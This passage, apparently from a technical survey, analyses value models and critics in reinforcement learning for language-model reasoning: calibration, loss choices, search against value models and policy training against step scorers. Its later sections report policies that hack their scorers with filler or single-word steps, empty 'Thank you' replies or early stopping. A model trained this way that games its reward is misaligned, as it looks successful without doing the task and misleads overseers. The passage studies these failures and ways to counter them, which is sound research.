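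If training included this step, as the paper's discussion implies, the overall imbalance can't explain why the policies differed. Errors that vary between prefixes can, because subtracting one number from the whole batch doesn't correct a critic that is too high on hard problems and too low on easy ones. The critic trained with squared error showed this pattern on AIME. If it predicts 0.6 for a prefix whose true value is 0.1, a rare success gets an advantage of +0.4 instead of +0.9, which would fit the low pass@256 of the policy trained with it.

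### Calibration and discrimination

A lower Brier score can come from two different improvements. Group the prefixes by prediction, and let group $k$ contain a share $w_k$ of them, with prediction $v_k$ and observed success rate $o_k$. If the overall success rate is $\bar o$, then

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k w_k(v_k-o_k)^2-\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o)$$

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, which is how well the predictions separate prefixes with different success rates. The last term depends only on the data.

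Suppose half the prefixes have a value of 0.25 and half have 0.75:

| Critic's predictions | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.65 and 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0625 | 0.2875 |
| 0.5 for every prefix | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The critic that always outputs 0.5 has a better Brier score than the one that outputs 0.65 and 0.95, even though its output doesn't distinguish the prefixes. A simple correction after training could turn 0.65 into 0.25 and 0.95 into 0.75, but no correction applied to a constant output can separate the prefixes.

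The advantages in *Start Classifying* suggest that the HL-Gauss critic gained on calibration and not on discrimination. Since the advantage is the outcome minus the prediction, we can work backwards to the mean predictions at step 300:

| Critic | Right responses | Wrong responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.773 | 0.597 | 0.176 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.542 | 0.466 | 0.076 |

The difference between the average predictions for right and wrong responses was more than twice as large with squared error as with HL-Gauss. A critic can also widen this difference by making its predictions more extreme, so the result doesn't prove that squared error discriminates better. A measure based only on the order of the predictions would test this, but the paper doesn't report one. For a calibrated critic, the difference equals the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic explains.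 If the HL-Gauss critic was calibrated on these responses, it explained only about 8 percent.

Which property matters more depends on how training uses the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, both kinds of error add noise to the advantages. At a smaller $\lambda$, credit for a token comes from the change in value at that token, so an error that stays constant through the response cancels. An error remains if the value doesn't rise at a good step or fall at a bad one.

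Work that reuses critics as confidence scores gives more evidence that critics trained with squared error can discriminate. In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal or the price of an appliance. The reward fell smoothly as the error grew, so a critic trained with squared error on the observed returns learned to predict how accurate each estimate would be. The critic's confidence tracked the actual errors much better than the answer's token probabilities or the model's stated confidence did.

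Dhaliwal and colleagues judged the critic by discarding its least confident estimates first and measuring how quickly the remaining error fell, compared with discarding the worst estimates first. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.35 to every prediction would not change it. The result therefore supports squared error on discrimination but does not test its calibration.

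### What 101 bins add to two

In the main runs, each HL-Gauss target was a narrow bump at 0 or 1, with about 95 percent of its weight on three neighbouring bins. The extra bins therefore added no information about the outcome beyond what the Bernoulli critic received.

The loss itself shows this. Let $u$ be the total weight that the critic puts on the upper half of the range. For a successful attempt with target weights $c_i$, the cross-entropy splits exactly into

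$$-\sum_i c_i\log p_i=-\log u-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{upper}}c_i\log\frac{p_i}{u}$$

The first part is the ordinary log loss for a prediction of $u$. The second part compares the shape of the critic's upper weights with the shape of the bump, which is the same for every success. The loss for a failure splits in the same way. Once the critic has learned the two shapes, its predicted value is $u$ and its loss is log loss plus a constant.

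HL-Gauss beat the Bernoulli critic by 3.24 points on average accuracy. Unless that was luck, the gain must come from how the extra bins affect training. One of the paper's two explanations is that with a single linear output, each example can change the critic's last hidden layer only along one direction, whereas a layer with 101 outputs can combine many directions. By the paper's own account, this explanation is not enough, because the one-hot critic had the same 101 outputs and the lowest average accuracy of the five critics.

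With right-or-wrong rewards, the extra directions also disappear as training goes on. Write $c^{1}$ and $c^{0}$ for the success and failure bumps, and $w_i$ for the output weights of bin $i$. Once the critic has learned the shapes, the gradient at the hidden layer is

$$(u-G)\sum_i\left(c^{1}_i-c^{0}_i\right)w_i$$

for both outcomes. Only the factor $u-G$ varies between examples, so the gradient is again confined to one direction. Any benefit from the wider output has to come earlier, while the critic is still learning the shapes, or from small departures from them.

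The other explanation, that smoothing keeps the predicted weights away from the point where one bin has all the weight and the loss is nearly flat, holds only within each bump. The value depends on how the weight is split between the bumps. When all the upper logits rise together, the curvature of the loss is $u(1-u)$, where $u$ is the total weight on the upper bins, exactly as in the Bernoulli critic. On a prefix that will almost certainly fail, $u$ is close to zero, so the loss is just as flat as the Bernoulli critic's in the direction that changes the value.

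More general theory doesn't distinguish between the two critics either. *XQC* proves that, under its assumptions, cross-entropy has a bounded condition number (the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest) and squared error does not. This helps explain why gradient descent works better with cross-entropy, but a two-bin critic also uses cross-entropy. Ayoub and colleagues' regret bound for their categorical loss is worse than the one for log loss by a factor equal to the number of categories.

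More bins are more clearly useful when the targets are fractions. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang and colleagues trained a language model on human and synthetic probability labels to estimate how likely a statement is in a given context. They also spread each label over bins with a Gaussian, and used the mean of the predicted distribution as the estimate. A label of 0.5 then puts its weight in the middle, whereas a two-bin model would have to split it between the ends.

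Their analysis shows why they needed more than a loss on the mean. A distribution with all its weight on the middle bin has the same mean as one with half its weight on each end bin, so neither regression on the mean nor a ranking loss on it can determine which one the model learns. The difference matters to a user who reads off the most likely bin, but not to PPO, which uses only the mean. For pairs with a known order, they kept the cross-entropy loss and added a ranking loss to it.

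### The missing bounded control

The switch to HL-Gauss in *Start Classifying* also bounded the critic's output. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare HL-Gauss with a bounded squared-error critic in language-model training.

The most closely related results conflict. Qi and colleagues improved PPO by bounding the output of a critic trained with squared error. Farebrother and colleagues tried a looser bound on Atari and found no improvement in either online or offline training.

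The Bernoulli critic's output is also bounded, yet its average accuracy was no higher than that of unbounded squared error. The bound alone therefore probably doesn't explain HL-Gauss's lead in average accuracy, though this evidence is indirect. On pass@256, every critic with a bounded output beat squared error. Either the bound or cross-entropy could account for much of that gain.

### Calibrating after training

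If a critic's main fault is miscalibration, correcting its scores may take less work than changing its loss. Most of the evidence concerns step scorers. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on solutions from six policies, treating its scores as probabilities of success. Its ECE was 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME problems, mostly because its scores were too high. The scorer's only input is the text, so it gives the same score whether a weak or a strong policy has to finish the solution.

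When the score determines how much computation to use, an overestimate leads to too few attempts. A 99 percent chance of at least one success from a prefix with value $p$ requires about $\log 0.01/\log(1-p)$ attempts. The half-written solution needs 16, but a score of 0.6 would result in only six, which give an 82 percent chance of at least one success.

Park and colleagues sampled continuations for 500 training problems, replaced the scorer's output layer with one that predicts quantiles of the success rate, and fine-tuned it. They used the median as the corrected score and a low quantile when they wanted a cautious score. The targets are success rates from many continuations, so the median doesn't collapse to zero as it would if they were single outcomes. The ECE on AIME fell to between 0.004 and 0.098.

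Some of that improvement is easier to achieve than it looks. The weakest policy, Llama-3.2-1B, solved 0.42 percent of AIME attempts, so a scorer that always output 0 would have an ECE of about 0.0042, almost the same as the recalibrated scorer's 0.0041. Park and colleagues warn that a predictor can have a low ECE even if it ignores its input.

Simpler corrections, such as rescaling all the logits or fitting one increasing curve from scores to success rates, worked when a scorer's estimates were too high everywhere, but they typically failed on AIME. These corrections use only the score, whereas the fine-tuned layer could also use the type of question and the position of the step. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) replaced quantile regression with optimal transport, which learns to map one distribution onto another. This reduced calibration error in most cases, especially for the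 weakest policies, but did not reduce it where the original scorer was already well calibrated.

Qiao and colleagues improved calibration without changing the basic loss. They trained several output heads with cross-entropy, used held-out data to learn which heads to rely on for which prefixes, and then shifted weight towards the lower predictions. Averaged over four tests, the Brier score was 17 percent lower and the ECE 28 percent lower than for a single cross-entropy scorer. These gains are about as large as those from switching losses in *Start Classifying*. Another scorer learned a Beta distribution over the success rate, which is more expressive than a single probability. It was worse calibrated than plain cross-entropy, with an average Brier score of 0.225 against 0.209, but slightly better at picking answers from 16 candidates, with 55.7 percent correct against 55.0 percent.

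## Search against a value model

*Start Classifying* measured calibration on prefixes that a policy generated without search. A search generates many candidates and keeps those with the highest scores, which are the most likely to be overestimates. A value model can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary prefixes and still overestimate the value of those a search selects.

### Why the winning score is too high

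Suppose 16 candidate steps each lead to success half the time, and a value model scores each one at 0.5 plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The largest of the 16 errors averages about 0.18, so the highest-scoring step scores about 0.68 on average. With 100 such candidates, the average top score rises to about 0.75, though the chosen step still succeeds only half the time.

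For errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average inflation among $n$ candidates is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates $n$ but in proportion to the size of the errors $\sigma$, so halving the errors reduces it more than cutting the candidates from 100 to 16.

The search in this example wastes compute but does no harm, because all the candidates are equally good. When candidates differ in quality, picking the highest-scoring one still beats picking at random, as long as the errors are independent and equally large for every candidate. Search makes results worse when the errors favour bad candidates, for example because the errors are larger on unfamiliar text.

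Suppose one candidate in ten is unlike the training data. These odd candidates succeed only 20 percent of the time, and their scores are again right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. A random candidate then succeeds 47 percent of the time, and the best of 10 succeeds 48 percent of the time. The success rate falls to about 41 percent for the best of 100 and about 25 percent for the best of 1,000, because the winner is increasingly likely to be an odd candidate whose score is too high by chance.

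### Where each search uses the scores

Best-of-N samples $N$ complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. The value model scores only finished solutions, and selection happens only once.

Beam search selects among candidates after every step. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee et al., 2024) describes a version in which the policy generates $N$ first steps and the search keeps the $N/M$ with the highest scores. The policy then generates $M$ continuations of each, for $N$ in total, and the cycle repeats. Lookahead search is a variant that extends each candidate by a few more steps before scoring it.

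Monte Carlo tree search keeps earlier branches and can return to them. It repeatedly walks down the tree, favouring branches with high values or few visits, and adds new steps at the end. It then estimates the value of the new prefix and averages that estimate into the value of every prefix above it. The estimate can come from the value model or from completing the solution and scoring the result.

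Selecting candidates at every step exploits the value model's errors more than selecting once at the end. Suppose each of ten steps adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the predicted log-odds, and these errors accumulate. The highest-scoring of 16 complete solutions then has an average total error of 0.56. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 candidates at every step generates the same amount of text but raises the average total error to 1.77. If the true value is 0.5, the model predicts about 0.64 for the solution from the first search and about 0.85 for the one from the second.

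The second search also moves far from the training data. A step with the largest error among 16 candidates is not unusual, but ordinary sampling would produce ten such steps in a row only about once in a trillion solutions. The value model has almost certainly never been trained on the outcome of such a solution, so training has not corrected the score it gives one.

Repeated selection can also discard good prefixes. If the last good prefix survives each selection with probability 0.95, it survives 20 selections only 36 percent of the time. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, stress that beam search can't recover a discarded prefix, however accurate the later scores are. Their theorems cover beams scored by the language model's own probabilities, but beam search with a value model can't recover one either.

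### What happens as search grows

Snell and colleagues guided a PaLM 2 model on 500 competition problems with a step scorer trained on success rates estimated from sampled continuations. With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget rose towards 256 solutions, the advantage shrank, and beam search often did worse than best-of-N. On the easier problems, beam search got worse as its budget grew, whereas best-of-N did not. On moderately hard problems beam search stayed ahead, and on the hardest fifth neither method made much progress.

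Some beam search solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. Both are signs that the search was exploiting the scorer. Lookahead search generally did worst for a given amount of compute, partly because looking ahead uses up the budget.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution reaches the right answer. On GSM8K, search with a step scorer led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution, but trailed by about 5 points at 32 solutions. On the harder MATH problems, repeated sampling overtook search with a value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search fell behind even though it used more compute, generating eight candidates for each surviving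 prefix.

In 77 to 89 percent of failed searches with a value model, the search had at some step discarded every prefix that could still have led to a right answer. Search fell further behind on unfamiliar problems. When the training data left out the hardest level of MATH, search trailed by 33 points on that level, compared with 24 when the data included it. Coverage somewhat overstates the harm, though. Beams that share a prefix produce less varied answers, which lowers coverage even if the scorer is good, and a user who needs one answer still has to choose among the samples.

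In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), tree search did not improve the accuracy of the chosen answer. On 23 sets of mathematics problems, best-of-8 averaged 72.7 percent, beam search 71.9 and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2. These differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated far more text. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect value model would show some decline, because more of the outcome still depends on chance at an early step.

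How far search can grow depends on the scorer. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One was a step scorer, and the other was perplexity, a measure of how predictable the policy finds its own text. At width 4, the search chose among 16 candidates at each step. The table gives accuracy in percent:

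| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Step scorer, width 1 | Step scorer, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The two declines under perplexity are only 1.2 to 1.5 times their standard errors, but the contrast with the step scorer is clear. Dalal and colleagues explain it with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

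$$\hat n = 1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the one right candidate and the wrong ones. Beyond $\hat n$, the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the right one.

Selection can still help with more than $\hat n$ candidates. With $\Delta=\sigma$, $\hat n$ is less than 3, but the right candidate among 16 has the highest score about 26 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick. A real decline therefore needs another cause, such as perplexity favouring fluent but wrong steps. The experiment stopped at width 4, so it doesn't show where the step scorer would stop helping.

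Value-guided search, by Wang and colleagues, kept improving as the number of solutions grew to 256. At its best settings, it discards only half the candidates after each block of 4,096 tokens. Responses end by 16,384 tokens, so each one goes through at most four selections. The method then adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 256 solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics competitions was 39.7 percent with a plain majority vote, 43.2 percent with a weighted vote without search, and 45.7 percent with search followed by a weighted vote. Searching in smaller blocks gave worse results. Search followed by choosing the single highest-scoring solution did no better than a weighted vote without search. A vote is safer because one overrated solution rarely outweighs many others.

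The value model was trained on completions by the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and it helped a 14-billion-parameter policy less. Search beat majority voting by 1.4 points overall but did worse on AIME 2025, where it scored 59.6 percent and majority voting scored 67.0 percent.

More careful scoring can also extend the useful range. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) checked each of Gemini 1.5 Pro's solutions up to 50 times, and accuracy rose most when the numbers of solutions and checks increased together. Averaging 50 checks would not remove errors they all share, but if their errors were independent, it would reduce a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.014, and the highest-scoring of 100 solutions would be overrated by only about 0.04.

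### When order is enough

Unlike the rStar-Math comparison of preference pairs with squared error, none of these experiments changed only the loss. But the rStar-Math comparison did not test which loss produces a value model that stays reliable for longer as search increases.

Best-of-N on a single prompt depends only on the order of the scores. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the ranking loss nor the winner. The tests in which Li and Li's ranking scorer outperformed one trained with log loss were best-of-N tests. Beam search also needs only the order of its current candidates, but these may have different prefixes, and a scorer trained only on alternatives from the same prefix has not learned to compare them.

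A weighted vote adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer, so its result depends on the values of the scores as well as their order. Suppose one solution scores 0.9 and two others, which agree on a different answer, score 0.4 each. The first answer wins 0.9 to 0.8. Adding 0.2 to every score keeps the solutions in the same order, but the first answer now loses 1.1 to 1.2.

In value-guided search, a Bradley-Terry model scored 42.3 percent, compared with 45.7 percent for the cross-entropy value model. But the Bradley-Terry model was trained only on complete responses, so this comparison doesn't show that the loss caused the difference.

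Prefixes of different lengths are also harder to compare. Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree. In Cinquin and colleagues' tests, it solved 46.0 percent of problems, while a greedy search that used the same scorer but compared only next steps from the same prefix solved 71.6 percent. One likely reason is that the scorer rates whether steps are correct, so a short correct prefix can outscore a longer one that is closer to the answer.

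Deciding when to abandon a prefix requires actual probabilities. Suppose finishing a prefix takes 3,000 tokens and succeeds 5 percent of the time, while a fresh attempt takes 8,000 tokens and succeeds 25 percent of the time. Finishing such prefixes takes an average of 60,000 tokens per success, and starting again takes 32,000. If the value model outputs 0.10 instead of 0.05, the estimate for finishing drops to 30,000, and the search finishes the prefix when it should start again.

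The same applies to dividing a budget between prompts. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that giving every prompt the same share is inefficient. Suppose a program can check answers, and we have 20 attempts for two problems with values of 0.5 and 0.05. Giving each problem ten attempts solves 1.40 problems on average, while giving the easier one five and the harder one 15 solves 1.51. We can't find this split from scores that include an arbitrary constant for each problem.

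A rougher method uses the scores only to rank problems by difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted problems into five difficulty levels by average score and chose the best search settings for each level. With 16 solutions, this nearly matched best-of-N with 64. The comparison did not count the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

For graded rewards, *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses the upper tail of each prefix's reward distribution to guide the search, aiming to maximize the expected reward of the best response within a budget.

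### Ranking heuristics for planning

The best evidence for training on order comes from automated planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Its heuristic estimates the remaining cost, so lower scores are better. The program keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest total

$$f(s)=\alpha\,g(s)+\beta\,h(s)$$

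where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ is the heuristic. Greedy best-first search uses only $h$, while the algorithm A* uses $g+h$.

*Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2016) found that heuristics trained to rank states worked better than those trained by least squares. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2023) proved that a search explores only states on an optimal path if and only if the next state on that path always has a strictly lower $f$ than every other state waiting to be explored. Even exact costs-to-goal don't guarantee this, because states can tie on $f$.

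Their loss compares each state $s_i$ on a known solution with each competitor $s_j$ on the list:

$$\log\left(1+e^{f(s_i)-f(s_j)}\right)$$

This is the pairwise logistic loss where lower scores are better. For A*, $f$ includes the known cost $g$, so training with this loss also gives the heuristic the right scale.

They tested the losses on eight kinds of problem, including Sokoban, mazes and sliding tiles. The averages over their 16 test settings, in percent of problems solved, are:

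| Search | Squared error | Ranking, solution states only | Ranking, with competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 67.8 | 74.2 | 79.6 |
| Greedy best-first | 72.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 |

The last column uses the ranking loss designed for each search. Its lead over squared error comes partly from extra data, because the squared-error heuristic was trained only on states along the solution. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) shows how such a heuristic can have zero loss on the solution and still give wrong estimates for neighbouring states, which the search has to reject.

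The middle column is the fairer comparison because both losses used the same states. Ranking still led by 6.4 points with A*, although the elevator-control domain accounted for more than a third of that lead. With greedy search, the lead was only 1.8 points. Chrestien and colleagues' claim that ranking is always better is too strong, since several results were ties and a few slightly favoured squared error.

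Competitors on the list can be at different depths, so these results show that a ranking loss can teach comparisons across depths if the training pairs include them. Most pairs in rStar-Math and PRISM compare candidates at the same depth.

### Reducing the damage

One remedy is to rely less on the scores. Yu and colleagues sampled the surviving prefixes from a softmax over the scores instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones. This raised the share of selections that kept at least one usable prefix by 2 to 12 percentage points. Completing each prefix once and scoring the finished solution raised it by 2 to 6 points. They measured single selections, so the effect on final answers may be smaller.

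Averaging an ensemble of value models reduces the errors themselves. If four models make independent errors, the error of their average has half the standard deviation of a single model's, and the highest of the 16 scores in the opening example falls from 0.68 to 0.59. Independent errors are hard to get, because critics that share a starting model and training data tend to make the same mistakes, as Liu and colleagues found in PPO.

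The search can use disagreement within an ensemble by ranking candidates by a lower confidence bound, which is the average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation between models. In the example with odd candidates, subtracting two standard deviations would raise the success rate of the best of 1,000 from 25 to about 49 percent, provided the models disagree more about the odd candidates. If all the models overrate the same text and agree on its score, the penalty is too small to correct the error.

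Dalal and colleagues propose subtracting the expected inflation from the winning score, but leave testing this to future work. Subtracting the same amount from every score in a set of candidates can't change the winner. The correction could still help in deciding whether to stop a search, or in comparing winners from sets of different sizes.

A value model trained only on the reference model's text may be accurate on that text, but it isn't guaranteed to stay accurate on the text it steers the model towards. Training on the search's own prefixes addresses this problem more directly. Zhou and colleagues let the guided policy write up to a random point and had the reference model finish the solution. They added the observed reward to the training data, retrained the value model and repeated the process.

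In the opening example, the selected prefixes score 0.68 but their outcomes average 0.5, so training on them would lower their scores. This corrects errors that follow a pattern the model can learn, such as overrating repetitive steps. The next search may find different errors, so data collection has to continue as the search changes.

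## Policy training against a value model

Training can run into errors in a value model that a search would rarely find, because training changes the policy over many updates, while a search only chooses among texts that the policy already writes. The harm from these errors depends on whether training subtracts the predictions from the return as a baseline, lets them replace part of the return when $\lambda$ is below 1, or uses them as the reward.

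### Predictions as a baseline

The policy update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. Let $b(s)$ be a baseline that depends only on the prefix. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, its contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]=b(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0$$

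The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. A baseline, however inaccurate, therefore can't change the expected direction of the update.

Suppose a critic outputs 1.3 for the half-written solution, whose true value is 0.25. At $\lambda=1$, a success gets an advantage of -0.3 and a failure gets -1.3. Training discourages every sampled attempt, but it discourages failures more, and the expected update is the same as with a correct critic. The updates are noisier, though, because the mean squared advantage rises from 0.1875 to 1.29.

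At $\lambda=1$, the advantage of a step doesn't include the critic's predictions for later prefixes, so the policy gains nothing by steering towards text that the critic overrates. Shan and colleagues give this as the reason value models resist reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing the task.

The proof that a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged assumes that the critic predicts an attempt's value before training on its outcome. The proof also applies only to the plain policy gradient. PPO's clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, so after the first update on a batch, a bad baseline can slightly change the expected direction of the update.

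### Errors that enter when $\lambda$ is below 1

Suppose the policy chooses equally often between a good step, after which it succeeds half the time, and a weak step, after which it succeeds a quarter of the time. The value before the choice is 0.375. The critic is right about that prefix and about the good step, but it outputs 0.7 after the weak one. If one more action finishes the solution, the advantage of the first step is

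$$\hat A_0=V(s_1)-V(s_0)+\lambda\,\big(G-V(s_1)\big)$$

With $q$ as the true chance of success after the step, this averages to $(1-\lambda)V(s_1)+\lambda q-V(s_0)$. A share $1-\lambda$ of the critic's error at the next prefix enters the advantage:

| $\lambda$ | Good step | Weak step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.125 | -0.125 |
| 0.95 | +0.125 | -0.103 |
| 0 | +0.125 | +0.325 |

At $\lambda=0$, training favours the weak step. At $\lambda=0.95$, the error has little effect only because the example has two actions. If the critic overrates $k$ prefixes in a row by the same amount, the share of that error that enters the estimate is $1-\lambda^k$. At $\lambda=0.95$, the share is 56 percent for 16 tokens, which is enough to make the weak step look better, and 99 percent for 100 tokens.

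Length-adaptive GAE doesn't remove this exposure. With the setting Qi and colleagues chose, about 92 percent of an error that lasts for the whole response still enters the first token's advantage.

Direct Advantage Policy Optimization, by Liu and colleagues, is fully exposed to the critic's errors, but two features limit the damage. The policy trains on a fixed set of steps, so it can't go looking for new text that the critic overrates. Its loss also has a finite target:

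$$\left(\frac{\hat A}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^2$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to it. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an advantage is too high by 0.1, the loss aims to make the step about 2.7 times as likely as it should be, and then stops.

### Step scores as rewards

When a score is part of the reward, the policy can learn to raise it without improving the solution. The simplest design adds up the scores of all the steps, so an extra step with a positive score raises the total even if it doesn't contribute to the solution.

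In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems and added a step scorer's outputs to the reward for a right answer. The policy learned to write many short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. A right answer was worth 5 points and a step could earn up to 1, so six filler steps scored at 0.9 each earned more than a right answer.

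Summing a value model's outputs over the steps of a solution rewards filler, even if the model is perfect. If a solution is 90 percent likely to succeed, ten filler steps that leave that chance unchanged each have a true value of 0.9, so they add 9 to the sum.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by rewarding changes in the score. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the standard form, in which $\Phi$ is any estimate of how good a state is and a step from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra

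$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma=1$, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the extra rewards add up to $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the policy can't affect it. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that this shaping shifts the objective by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. This holds even if $\Phi$ is inaccurate or changes during training.

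Suppose a useful step raises the value of a half-written solution from 0.25 to 0.5, three filler steps leave it there, and the final answer is correct. The changes in value are +0.25, three zeros and -0.5 at the end, and the correct answer adds 1, so the total is 0.75 with or without the filler. This total equals the advantage at $\lambda=1$ when $\Phi$ is the critic's value, because each shaped reward is then a temporal-difference residual. This kind of shaping is therefore as safe as subtracting a baseline. A smaller $\lambda$ weakens that guarantee because it shrinks the later changes, which then no longer cancel the earlier ones.

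If designers keep the last score instead of setting it to zero, the policy can also earn reward for a wrong solution that the model scores too highly. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, rewards final progress so that failed attempts still provide a training signal. Any attempt that passes earns more than any attempt that fails, but a policy that passes less often can earn more on average. For example, a policy that always reaches a progress score of 0.9 without passing earns 0.9 on average, while one that passes half the time and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.5.

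Many dense rewards don't have the shaping form. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which language models design rewards, don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so a bad output can change it. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts, and even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score best.

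Gao and colleagues tried two other remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step score and caps the result at zero, so no step can earn a positive reward. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, so the step rewards for a whole solution add up to the first step's score. These were the accuracies on the MATH test set, in percent:

| Reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answer |
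|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Right answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With both | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, so the rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's own score. Training therefore still favours steps that the scorer overrates, although adding more of them no longer raises the total reward. Across six models, using both remedies raised average accuracy by 0.4 points for the most likely answer and 1.2 points for sampled answers, compared with rewarding only the right answer. These gains from bounding the step scores were much smaller than the losses from summing them.

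### Summed and minimum credit

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed PURE, which judges a solution by its worst step. Steps up to and including the worst one share its score as their return, and later steps get zero. Suppose a failed solution has two sound opening steps followed by two mistakes:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.8 | 0.7 | -0.9 | -0.5 |
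| Summed return | 0.1 | -0.7 | -1.4 | -0.5 |
| Minimum return | -0.9 | -0.9 | -0.9 | 0 |

Summed credit rewards the opening of this failed solution, and a response that stopped after step 2 would earn 1.5. Cheng and colleagues saw policies learn to exploit this by writing preliminary thoughts and never solving the problem. Under minimum credit, extra sound steps don't increase the credit, but stopping after step 2 still earns 0.7 instead of -0.9, so the policy still has an incentive to stop before risking a mistake.

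Their experiments match both parts of this example. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training with summed credit collapsed at step 25. Training with minimum credit stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3 percent for training on checked answers. At step 270 the policy still began to hack the scorer, writing empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." The score for each step is based only on the text up to that point, so it can't reflect that the response is about to end.

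Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3 percent. This mixture of value-model scores and checked answers led checked answers alone by 5 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from nine problems on one 40-problem test, though the mixture also had the highest average with two other policies.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found the mixture less reliable. They used PURE's code with a step scorer trained on human labels, and all three policies eventually hacked the scorer, even with the checked answers added. One policy started hacking earlier with the checked answers than without them.

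Other ways of combining step scores can also be exploited. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that padding raises an average score whenever the added steps score above the existing average. Using the minimum score instead prevents this, but it doesn't stop edits to the lowest-scoring step or help when the scorer is confidently wrong. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) rewarded the part of a solution before its first error, and the policy learned to split its work into many tiny steps. Leaving the last part of that prefix unrewarded reduced the number of steps.

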